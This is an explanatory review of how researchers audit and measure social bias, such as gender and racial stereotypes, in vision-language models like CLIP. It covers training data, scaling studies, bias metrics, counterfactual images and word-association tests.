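# Auditing and reducing social bias in vision-language models with human-readable descriptors

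## How a vision-language model uses words, and how it inherits social bias

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that learns from images and text together. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. People use these models to search photo collections, sort images into categories and moderate content, and developers build them into chatbots and image generators. The models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, and they pick up social stereotypes in the process. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which CLIP matched images of female astronauts more closely with "a smiling housewife" than with "an astronaut".

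Because these models compare pictures with words, an auditor can use words to examine them. Some methods list the phrases that a model associates with an image, while others build classifiers on named concepts or label parts of the network with text. The auditor then edits or deletes the parts that seem to carry a stereotype. How well this editing can work depends on how the model learns to connect words with pictures.

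### Two encoders and one score

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents it. The text encoder does the same for a phrase or sentence. Both lists have the same length, so a program can treat them as arrows in the same space and compute the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the similarity score, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

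Training gives the score its meaning. For the original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. They then trained the model on batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text pairings, of which N are correct. Contrastive training adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the N correct pairings and lower those of the N² − N incorrect ones.

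OpenAI's team first tried a model that predicts each caption word by word, but dropped it because it learned too slowly. Matching whole captions to pictures is easier. Training on this task encourages the model to encode any feature of a picture that helps identify the right caption, even if a person wouldn't consider that feature part of the caption's meaning. For example, if captions with the word "nurse" mostly accompany photographs of women, signs that the person is a woman help the model find the right caption.

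### From labels to descriptors

CLIP can classify pictures given only the names of the classes, whereas a conventional image classifier must be trained on thousands of labelled examples. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the user puts each name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the resulting texts through the text encoder, and assigns the picture to the class whose text has the highest similarity score. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. Using the template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, partly because a lone word like "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete.

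The program converts the scores into shares that add up to 100% by multiplying each score by a constant, taking the exponential, and dividing each result by the total of the results. Training sets the constant, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. Suppose the constant is 100 and a hospital uses three labels to classify two photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, both wearing the same white coat. The scores here are invented.

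| Label text | Score, man | Share | Score, woman | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a doctor." | 0.26 | 73% | 0.26 | 27% |
| "A photo of a nurse." | 0.25 | 27% | 0.27 | 73% |
| "A photo of a chef." | 0.20 | 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.1% |

The two photographs match "doctor" equally well, but a difference of 0.02 in their scores for "nurse" is enough to change the answer. The shares also depend on which words are in the list. A photograph of a plumber would still be labelled a doctor, a nurse or a chef, because those are the only options.

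The user can write any text instead of class names, including descriptors. A descriptor is a short phrase that names something visible in an image or attributed to what it shows, such as "wears a tie" or "looks trustworthy". A concept bottleneck is a classifier that extends this idea by first scoring an image on named concepts and then predicting the class from those scores alone. Building one takes several more steps, which a later section describes. Both approaches appeal to auditors because their intermediate steps have names.

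### Encoders inside generative models

CLIP and its relatives are encoder models that output scores. The systems most people now use are generative models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. A generative model needs a component that turns the image into numbers its language model can process, and that component is often a CLIP-style encoder. *Scope* (2025), a paper on combining several image encoders, describes contrastively trained encoders as the most popular choice. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi-2.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL among the open generative models that build on SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP.

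Vision-language models are usually built by joining separable parts. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined each of 70 image encoders to each of three language models, making 210 generative models. They trained each one in the usual two stages: first only a small connecting layer, with the encoder and the language model frozen, and then the connecting layer and the language model together.

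There is only weak evidence that a biased encoder produces a biased generative model. Ramos and colleagues trained captioning and question-answering models on top of 29 CLIP models with different amounts of bias, then looked for correlations between the bias of each encoder and that of the models built on it. They found no consistent pattern across 28 combinations of bias measure, task and protected attribute (a characteristic such as gender, race or age by which an auditor compares groups). They attribute this to the image representations converging during the later training, whichever encoder they started from. So an audit of an encoder is informative about search, sorting and other uses that rely on its scores directly, but much less informative about a chatbot that contains it.

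### Two kinds of harm

"Bias" covers at least two complaints, one about portrayal and the other about unequal treatment. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, call the first representational harm, meaning outputs that affect what people believe about a social group, and so the group's standing. Their examples include a search for "doctor" that returns more men than women, and software that tags female doctors as nurses. The second, allocational harm, occurs when members of a group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources, typically in employment, finance or housing. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, liken quality-of-service harm, where a product works less well for some groups, to allocational harm because both distribute something unequally. A stereotyped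 portrayal entrenches the ranking of groups that makes such a distribution seem normal.

A single mistake can both stereotype someone and deprive her of opportunities. If software tags a female doctor as a nurse, it stereotypes her, and if a clinic's directory then leaves her out of a search for doctors, she may also lose patients. But one harm can occur without the other. Katzman and colleagues note that some tagging systems tend to give men's photographs tags about professions and women's photographs tags about appearance. These tags could all be accurate, in which case a check of error rates would find nothing wrong. Auditors therefore have to decide which harm they are looking for before they choose a measure, and the next section discusses that decision.

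### What the training pictures and captions contain

Bias can enter through who appears in the training images and through the words that accompany them. Until recently, researchers could estimate these only from small samples. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in all of the about 376 million image-caption pairs they had recovered from LAION-400M, a public training set collected from the web.

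A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people. The team discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, which left 200 million boxes in 108 million images. For each box, they recorded perceived gender, perceived race or ethnicity in seven groups, and a generated description of the person. There were too many images to label by hand, so they had three generative models label samples of several million, kept almost only the cases where all three agreed, and trained classifiers on those. Two people then labelled 648 images as a check. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their labels for race and ethnicity matched the classifier's at 0.64 and each other's at 0.65. The classifier is about as reliable as a second person, but people are only moderately reliable at labelling perceived race. In the check, the classifier never confused male with female, though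 it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

Men account for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. The classifier labelled the people in about 28% of the boxes White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black, and detected no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half. The captions are more skewed than these counts. Girrbach and colleagues retrieved every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the people in them with its normal share of the data. Men's share was 57% higher than expected. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about triple, and that of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, while the White and East Asian shares were each 22% lower. Among captions that a sentiment program scored as positive or negative, 33% of those for men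 were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern.

The models largely reproduce these patterns for gender. The team took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and computed the proportion of women in the images whose captions used each word, leaving out images that showed both genders. Then they measured how much closer each word's embedding lay to photographs of women than to photographs of men in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. In a linear fit, the proportion of women accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation in this measure, depending on which photographs they used, with the highest figure for photographs from LAION itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a related collection, the figures were 63% and 64%.

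This is strong evidence that the groups a word occurs with in the captions predict the direction of a model's bias on that word. It does not show how much bias rebalancing the captions would remove, since measuring that would require training a new model on the altered data. Using vision-language models to label the data is also somewhat circular, because a labeller that relies on stereotyped cues could make the data and the model look more alike than they are. The clean result on male and female in the human check suggests this effect is small for gender. For race, the test was inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who were not White.

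### Whether larger models are less biased

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (July 2026) examined whether larger models, which make fewer mistakes overall, are also less biased. They tested 194 public encoder models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. The models had learned from 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Besides ImageNet, the researchers used two tests with built-in misleading cues. In CelebA, models identify the hair colour of celebrities, and blonde men are the rare group. In UrbanCars, models classify cars as urban or country types, when both the background and a nearby object may point to the wrong answer. For these two tests, the researchers reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever subgroup a model handles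 worst.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size grows (percentage points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The bottom row is the most informative because it separates the effect of model size from that of training data, which is often better for large models. It covers 26 comparisons between models that differ in size but share their family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which the encoder cuts a picture). The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of the 26 comparisons, and lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA in 16.

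Sarridis and colleagues credit data instead, especially curated data. Their main example is a 25-percentage-point gap on UrbanCars, a bias test that uses images of cars, between models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered one of similar size. On CelebA, the other bias test and the only one that involves people, models trained on the same datasets average 78.0% and 77.7%. The two groups of models also differ in design, so curation may not explain the whole gap even on UrbanCars.

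Studies that measure stereotypes directly find less benefit from more data. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained encoder models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs, using the same amount of computing for each. The models matched random ImageNet pictures to the label "Male" rather than "Female" about 85% of the time at every scale. Their associations between gender and jobs, such as "secretary" and "manager", did not weaken either. Accuracy gaps between world regions did narrow from 10 to 100 billion pairs, while gaps between income levels narrowed slightly for two model sizes and widened for the third. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) also reports that hateful content in captions increased when the web-scraped LAION dataset grew from 400 million to 2 billion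 pairs.

Filtering training data may itself strengthen social bias. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly 131 CLIP models link groups with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. The choice of training dataset predicted the strength of these links, but the number of parameters and the number of image-text pairs did not. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered for high accuracy tended to have stronger links, and the strongest came from DFN, a family of datasets in which a neural network selects the pairs. The analysis pools tests about race, gender and age with tests about flowers and insects, so part of the effect may be that well-filtered data strengthens all kinds of associations, including stereotypes. In Sarridis and colleagues' ranking, a DFN dataset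 has the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so an auditor who chose a model on that score could well pick one with stronger stereotypes.

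## Choosing the harm, the people, the images and the measure

The same model can look biased on one test and fair on another. Before testing, an auditor must decide which use of the model to examine, which groups to compare, which images will represent those groups, and how to measure bias. These decisions depend on one another. For example, counting the men and women in the results makes sense for a photo search but not for a chatbot that answers in sentences.

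### The use and the groups

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, examined CLIP models as search engines for photographs of faces. Skewed results could cause both representational and allocational harm, for example if a recruiter who sees mostly men comes to favour male applicants. The team measured only how the results portrayed people. To show that skewed results affected hiring, an auditor would need data on recruiters' decisions.

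Some skewed results are accurate. A search for "19th century dockworker", for example, should return mostly men. Audits of portrayal therefore use texts that ought to have nothing to do with group membership, such as "a photo of a smart person". Berg and colleagues avoided word pairs such as "happy" and "sad", which describe an expression, and "beautiful" and "handsome", which already suggest a gender. Which texts ought to be neutral is a moral judgement, and auditors should state it openly.

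An audit groups people by the labels in its image collection, and collections assign these labels differently. Many audits use FairFace, which has 108,501 face photographs labeled with two categories of perceived gender and seven of perceived race. In the smaller Chicago Face Database, the people photographed described themselves. Perceived labels suit an audit of how a model responds to appearance, but they can differ from how the person identifies. Neither collection covers people outside its categories.

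### Counting who appears in search results

The most common measure for search comes from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's tool for finding job candidates. The auditor takes the top k results, where k might be 25 or 1,000, and computes the skew of each group:

skew = ln(group's share of the top k ÷ group's target share)

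MaxSkew is the largest skew of any group. Suppose a search for "a photo of a smart person" returns 1,000 images, 700 of men and 300 of women, and the target share for each is one half. The skew is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, for men and ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51, for women. MaxSkew is therefore about 0.34, meaning men have 1.4 times their target share.

A result with 700 women would give the same MaxSkew, so the auditor should also record which group gained. MaxSkew also depends on k. If a coin flip decided whether each of ten images showed a man or a woman, about three sets in four would have a 6–4 split or a more uneven one, giving a MaxSkew of at least 0.18 without any bias in the selection. When k approaches the size of the whole collection and the target is the collection's own make-up, MaxSkew falls toward zero however biased the ranking is.

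The choice of target can change MaxSkew as much as the ranking does. Geyik and colleagues allow the target to be based on a baseline population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. The 700 images above give a MaxSkew of 0.15 with a target of 60% men, and zero with a target of 70%. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey, calls skew strongly normative for this reason.

MaxSkew values are also hard to compare across attributes, because the highest possible value depends on the number of groups. With equal groups, it is ln 2, or 0.69, for two and ln 7, or 1.95, for seven. For one CLIP model on FairFace, Berg and colleagues measured an average of 0.233 for gender (two groups) and 0.549 for race (seven groups), and concluded that the racial bias was more than twice as large. As a fraction of its maximum, however, the value for race is slightly lower than the value for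 gender.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of all the groups' skews, weighted by each group's share of the results. In the example it is 0.7 × 0.336 + 0.3 × (−0.511), or about 0.08. It is zero only when the results match the target exactly. For whole rankings, Geyik and colleagues compute the divergence at every position and give early positions more weight, so that the first counts twice as much as the third. This avoids choosing a single k, but the result doesn't show which group is ahead. Even a perfectly alternating list scores above zero, because the first image has to belong to one group or the other.

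### Measuring associations between embeddings

The association effect size works directly on embeddings, so it needs no target. The auditor takes photographs of two groups, such as young and old people, and two sets of words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each photograph, the auditor subtracts the average similarity score with the unpleasant words from the average with the pleasant words. The effect size is then:

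d = (average difference for group 1 − average difference for group 2) ÷ standard deviation of the differences over all photographs

If the averages are 0.03 for young people and 0.01 for old people, and the standard deviation is 0.04, the effect size d is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.02, d would be 1, even though the gap is the same. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the groups separate, and you can't convert it into a number of people in search results.

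Berg and colleagues found that d varied too much with the model's design, the image set and even small changes in wording, so they used MaxSkew and KL divergence instead. Ghate and colleagues, who ran this kind of test on 131 CLIP models, tried to make the results more stable by using words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. This cut the variance by 34% in tests that used only text, but by only 4.8% overall. Some of the remaining variance reflects real differences between models. The choice of words also limits what a test can detect. A model might associate men and women equally with pleasantness and still associate women with nursing.

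In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these associations predict what a search returns, using two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2, a model from Salesforce. One experiment used 1,000 photographs for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. For each photograph, they computed a single-image effect size from 25 very pleasant and 25 very unpleasant words. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 sentences, such as "This is the word happy", and averaged the pleasantness ratings of the words in those matches. Other experiments searched for images with text, or measured links to social groups instead of pleasantness.

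Over 114 analyses, the average rank correlation between effect size and retrieval was 0.83. Forty-two of these were baselines, such as testing whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments on bias itself averaged about 0.82, so the baselines don't inflate the result. The weakest correlations include 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, both for BLIP-2 when using text to search for images.

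A high correlation is expected because the effect size and the search results come from the same similarity scores. The correlations also compare items within one group and one model, so they don't establish that a model with a larger d gives more skewed results than another model. They apply only to models used as they are, and the link becomes inconsistent when developers train a captioning or question-answering model on top of CLIP, as the previous section described.

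The same experiments show why it can be useful to combine attributes such as race and gender. On a scale standardised across the groups, the average association with pleasantness was −1.43 for Black women and +1.21 for Asian women. An auditor who compared all women with all men would have averaged these scores together and missed the difference.

### Comparing accuracy and outcomes

When each picture has a correct label, an auditor can compare error rates between groups. A common measure is the gap in true positive rate, the share of real cases in each group that the system finds. If a system tags 90 of 100 male doctors and 70 of 100 female doctors as doctors, the gap is 20 percentage points.

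Averages can hide large gaps. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) includes results for a CLIP model that classified people in FACET, a set of photographs with occupation labels. The gap between men and women averaged 9.3 points, but the largest was 48.9. A maximum like this may come from an occupation with few photographs, so it should be reported with the sample size.

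Ramos and colleagues apply KL divergence to accuracy. They scale the groups' accuracies to add up to 1, then compare them with equal shares. Accuracies of 80% and 60% give a divergence of about 0.01, and so do accuracies of 40% and 30%, because the scaling removes the overall level. An audit should therefore report the raw accuracies alongside the divergence.

There is no correct label for whether a stranger looks qualified or dangerous. An auditor can still compare how often each group receives an unfavourable answer, but a small gap between groups doesn't always mean that a model behaves well. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight generative models 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare, using 1,505 photographs of faces. For many of these questions, a face is not enough evidence and the right answer was "Cannot tell". Llama 3.2 Vision was the least cautious model,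 making an unsupported judgement on 99.0% of those questions. Because it did so for every group, its gap between groups was only 0.7 points, the smallest of the eight, and an auditor looking only at the gap would have ranked it the fairest.

### Separating people from their surroundings

Photographs of men tend to differ from photographs of women in clothing, pose and background. A model may respond to these differences as well as to gender, which makes it difficult to say what a bias score measures. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) checked four widely used image sets by training classifiers to guess gender from one aspect of a picture at a time. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Those given the background with the person blacked out were right 58% to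 66% of the time, and those given a version shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, which preserves little but colour, were right 56% to 68% of the time.

The team then altered the pictures slightly and measured bias again. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the MaxSkew of a standard CLIP model by an average of 16.6%, and lightly blurring the background changed it by 43% on one image set. For generative models, they measured the gap between how often a model answered "Yes" for men and for women to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. A light blur changed this gap by up to 175%, though large percentage changes are easy to reach when the original gap is small. Changing the lighting, which differs little between men's and women's pictures in three of the four sets, usually had a small effect. In one comparison, masking objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second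 most biased.

Whether the surroundings spoil an audit depends on the audit's purpose. A photo search ranks whole photographs, so its users see a skewed list whether gender or the surroundings caused the skew. An auditor who wants to attribute the skew to gender itself has to hold the surroundings constant, or at least report how much the score changes when they change, as Hirota and colleagues recommend. The subject of the pictures also affects the measured bias. Ramos and colleagues grouped one image set by content and measured gender bias in 29 CLIP models on each group. The model with the fourth-lowest bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. Some groups may have had little more than 100 images, so part of this difference is noise, but it is still a good reason to test on pictures like those the system will handle.

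Counterfactual images show the same scene with only the protected attribute changed. Many earlier sets consist of fully generated pictures, which may not look like real photographs and can carry the image generator's own stereotypes. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead started from 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations. It used Google's Nano Banana Pro image editor to replace each face with ten versions, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, giving 480 images. Measured changes were about six times as large inside the face region as outside it, but facial expression also shifted in 12.1% of the versions.

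Chen and colleagues tested five generative models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When choosing between a male and a female version of a person, the models tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the one to approach for directions. The instructions told the models to imitate society's snap judgements, even stereotyped ones, so these choices show that the models had learned the stereotypes but are weak evidence of how they would treat people.

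The salary tests avoid this problem. When asked to estimate a person's salary from a single picture, the models gave higher figures for men than for women. In a check on this result, the gap was about 13%. It was still 11% when the team kept only pictures in which the new face matched the gender of the original person, so mismatched faces and bodies don't explain it. In another test, the models acted as hiring managers and recommended a salary from a short biography and a portrait. Changing only the face changed the recommendation. Some models recommended much less for non-White chief executives, while in other occupations the racial differences shrank or reversed.

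The team also compared Gemini's salary estimates on these images with its estimates on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs. They measured how far each group's answers departed from the overall pattern. For Black people, the departure was about five times as large on the ordinary photographs, but on a question about education it was only half as large. Because the two sets show different people, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from context, but context can evidently hide a disparity as well as exaggerate one.

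### When a model refuses to answer

Chen and colleagues had to discard 19.2% of their paired comparisons, mostly because a model declined to choose. Refusing to judge someone's income or character from a face is sensible, but it leaves the auditor with less data. The remaining answers may also be unrepresentative if a model refuses more often for some groups or questions.

In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to answer bias tests. They sampled 300 prompts from each of four existing tests. Depending on the test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no usable answer to between 81% and 100% of the prompts, and GPT-5 to between 49% and 97%. A refusal rate of 98% leaves only six answers out of 300. A model that refuses direct questions about a person may still act on stereotypes when the conversation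 is about something else.

The team's own evaluation tests for this. The user's message mentions an attached photo of the user, then asks for something unrelated to it: a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term such as "entropy", or the answer to an exam question. No model refused these requests. The photos come from FairFace, whose images show little background. They reveal nothing about what the user knows or likes, so the character's job, the difficulty of the explanation and the accuracy of the answer should not vary with the user's gender or race.

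The score is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' actual shares and equal shares, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. If 70% of the stories about mechanics went to male users and 30% to female users, the distance would be 0.2 and the rescaled score 40. In the story task, gender scores for the 20 models ranged from 14.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48.0 for InternVL3.5-14B, an open model. GPT-5 scored 14.5. Scores in the other two tasks were mostly below 5. Models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another, so an auditor should choose tasks close to the intended use.

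The evaluation is good evidence that a model can stereotype even when it refuses most direct questions, since GPT-5 did refuse most of them but its stories still varied with the user's photo. The exact scores are less informative. In the story score, a job that appears in only one story counts as completely skewed, so a model that invents more varied characters will score higher for that reason alone. Shuffling the group labels and recomputing the score would show how much of it is due to chance. Another language model extracted the jobs from the stories, which adds a source of error that a later section discusses.

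### Matching the measure to the use

The table covers the measures defined so far. Later sections introduce two more. Cramér's V measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated, and bias amplification measures whether a classifier exaggerates a skew in its training data.

| Use of the model | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Photo search with a fixed number of results | MaxSkew at that number, with the favoured group named | Depends on the target |
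| Comparing whole rankings | KL divergence, weighted towards the top | Does not show which group is ahead |
| Early check of an encoder model | Association effect size | Changes with wording and images |
| Tagging or sorting pictures that have correct labels | Gap in true positive rates | Unreliable for rare classes |
| Questions about people in hiring, law or healthcare | Gap in unfavourable answers, plus the rate of unsupported judgements | A small gap can mean that the model judges everyone by their face |
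| General-purpose chatbot | Total variation distance on tasks unrelated to the photo | Chance alone raises the score |

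## Testing which descriptions a model attaches to which people

An auditor can look for stereotypes by checking which phrases a model matches most closely with which people. The auditor lists words such as "honest", "lazy" and "criminal", and puts each into a template like "a photo of a lazy person". The model computes a similarity score between each phrase and each of several thousand face photographs labeled by group, and the auditor compares the scores across groups.

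In a forced-choice test, the auditor uses zero-shot classification with descriptions of people as the labels and counts how often each group receives a harmful one. This resembles how a system sorts or tags pictures. The auditor can also take one phrase at a time and compare its average score between groups, or check who appears at the top of a search for it. Faces suit both tests because a face is not evidence of whether someone is honest or has committed a crime.

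### The 2021 audit of CLIP

OpenAI ran an early forced-choice audit on its own model, CLIP. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had the model sort 10,000 FairFace photographs using 21 labels. Fourteen labels named a race and gender, three were about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were non-human ("animal" and three kinds of ape).

| FairFace group | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
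|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the photographs, and to photographs of Black people far more often than to those of anyone else. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

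The high rate of crime labels for White people is harder to interpret. In a forced choice, a face can get the label "criminal" because it matches that word well or because it matches the other labels badly. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that CLIP matched White people to the label "white" less readily than it matched other groups to theirs. That would lead CLIP to assign crime labels to more White faces, even if it had no special association between White people and crime.

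The results for children show the same problem more clearly. People under 20 were the most likely to receive both kinds of harmful label, so the team added the label "child" and reran the test. According to Radford and colleagues, who report the same experiment, the share of children aged 3 to 9 with a crime-related or non-human label fell from 35.0% to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for every older age group it fell by 1.3 percentage points or less. The model was identical in both runs, but the original list included no good description of a child.

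The label list is therefore part of what an audit tests. If the audited system has a fixed list of tags, the auditor should use that list. Otherwise, the auditor should use a list that includes at least one accurate label for every photograph, report it in full, and check how much the results change when a few labels are added or removed.

The cut-off score also affects which labels appear. Agarwal and colleagues also tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress with 300 occupations as labels, this time keeping every label that scored above a cut-off. At 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A system that stores many tags per picture for later searches would expose these associations, while one that shows only its best guess would hide them.

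Later models did better on part of this test. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of selecting training data, repeated the test on its own best models and found that they gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of any group, but still gave many people crime-related ones. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested several leading models on more than 70,000 videos. The models were four to seven times as likely to give harmful labels to people with darker skin as to people with lighter skin, and larger encoders were more confident in their harmful predictions.

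### So-B-IT: a vocabulary of 374 words

Seven harmful labels can reveal only a few stereotypes. Hamidieh and colleagues built a much larger vocabulary, the Social Bias Implications Taxonomy (So-B-IT). Its 374 words fall into nine categories: appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, criminal justice, healthcare, media portrayal, politics, religion, and occupation. The team took words from earlier studies and asked GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the selection has a Western focus.

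They put each word into a template and scored it against the FairFace photographs. For each word and group, they then computed:

association score = (average similarity for the group − average similarity for everyone else) ÷ standard deviation over all photographs

This version of the association effect size from the previous section uses one phrase instead of two sets of words. Dividing by the standard deviation makes phrases comparable even if some produce a wider spread of similarities than others.

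The team also retrieved the 100 closest photographs for each word and measured how evenly they were divided between groups. The measure is normalised entropy, −Σ p ln p ÷ ln n, where p is each group's share of the results and n is the number of groups. An even split gives 1, a 70–30 split between two groups gives 0.88, and a single group gives 0. Some unevenness is due to chance. If a coin flip decided the gender of every result, about 13 of the 374 words would have a split more uneven than 60–40.

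Hamidieh and colleagues audited four versions of CLIP: OpenAI's original; OpenCLIP, an open version trained on two billion LAION pairs; FaceCLIP, trained on the LAION images that contain faces; and DebiasCLIP, which Berg and colleagues had adjusted to reduce gender bias. Across the four models, gender bias was strongest for occupations, and racial bias was strongest for religion, politics and education. OpenCLIP had the least racial bias and the most gender bias.

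DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. Compared with OpenAI's model, it associated "ambitious" and "rich" more strongly with White people, and "terrorist" more strongly with Middle Eastern men. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias can increase another. They may well be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debiasing. The OpenAI model they tested divides images into 32-pixel squares, while DebiasCLIP uses 16-pixel squares, so the two models differed even before debiasing. A better test would compare the same model before and after debiasing.

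The most detailed results are for OpenCLIP. Among the behaviour words, "ambitious" had the highest score for men (0.53) and "bossy" the highest for women (0.60). In the analysis that combined race and gender, over half of the photographs retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women.

Among the crime words, the top match was "terrorist" for Middle Eastern people (1.05), "felon" for Black people (0.37), "psychopath" for White people (0.32) and "gang-related" for Latino people (0.20). These scores differ greatly, but a list of top words alone doesn't show this, because every group has a top word in every category, however weak the association. The top crime word for men was "terrorist", at 0.75, while for women it was "abnormal", at 0.02, which is practically no association.

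To find out where the stereotypes came from, the team searched LAION-400M for captions that contained both a gendered pronoun and one of seven occupations. The pronouns were female in 69% of the captions with "nurse" and 72% of those with "maid", and male in 74% of those with "CEO". This fits the model's associations but is weak evidence of their cause. The team chose occupations that the model was already known to stereotype, and OpenCLIP was trained on the larger LAION-2B, not LAION-400M. A pronoun in a caption also may not refer to the person in the picture.

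Girrbach and colleagues provide a stronger test because their labels describe the people in the images themselves. They included 356 So-B-IT words in their comparison of training data with model bias. The relationship between the two was weaker for these words than for their main list of social roles. They suggest this is because So-B-IT contains many general adjectives, which often appear in captions unrelated to people.

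### Separating the word from the rest of the prompt and the face

A low association score can also have a cause unrelated to the word being tested. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, found that even the neutral phrase "a photo of a person" matched some groups better than others. In the CLIP model they tested, the phrase's similarity was highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men. To isolate the adjective's effect, they subtracted each face's similarity with the neutral phrase from its similarity with the description containing the adjective.

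So-B-IT's score has no such correction, which may affect one of its more troubling results. OpenCLIP retrieved few Black or Latino people for almost any behaviour word, good or bad. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a tagging system built on it could deny these groups ordinary human qualities. Every political word on the list also matched Black faces less well than other faces, with the highest score, for "populist", at −0.07. A low baseline similarity for Black faces would produce this pattern. Someone who never appears in search results is harmed either way, but an auditor could use the neutral phrase to tell whether the problem lies with particular words or with all of them.

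Smiling can distort a comparison between groups, just as clothing and backgrounds can. Hausladen and colleagues used 18,000 generated faces in which race, gender, age, smiling, lighting and pose vary independently. Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age did. Smiling also affected groups differently. Black women scored lowest of any group on competence when they smiled least and highest when they smiled most.

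Uncontrolled differences can also hide bias. The generated faces showed clear age patterns for Black women that did not appear in FairFace or in UTKFace, another collection of real photographs. The generated faces also varied more between individuals in the same group than when only race or gender changed, so an audit needs many faces per group.

### Bias-to-Text: finding words in a classifier's mistakes

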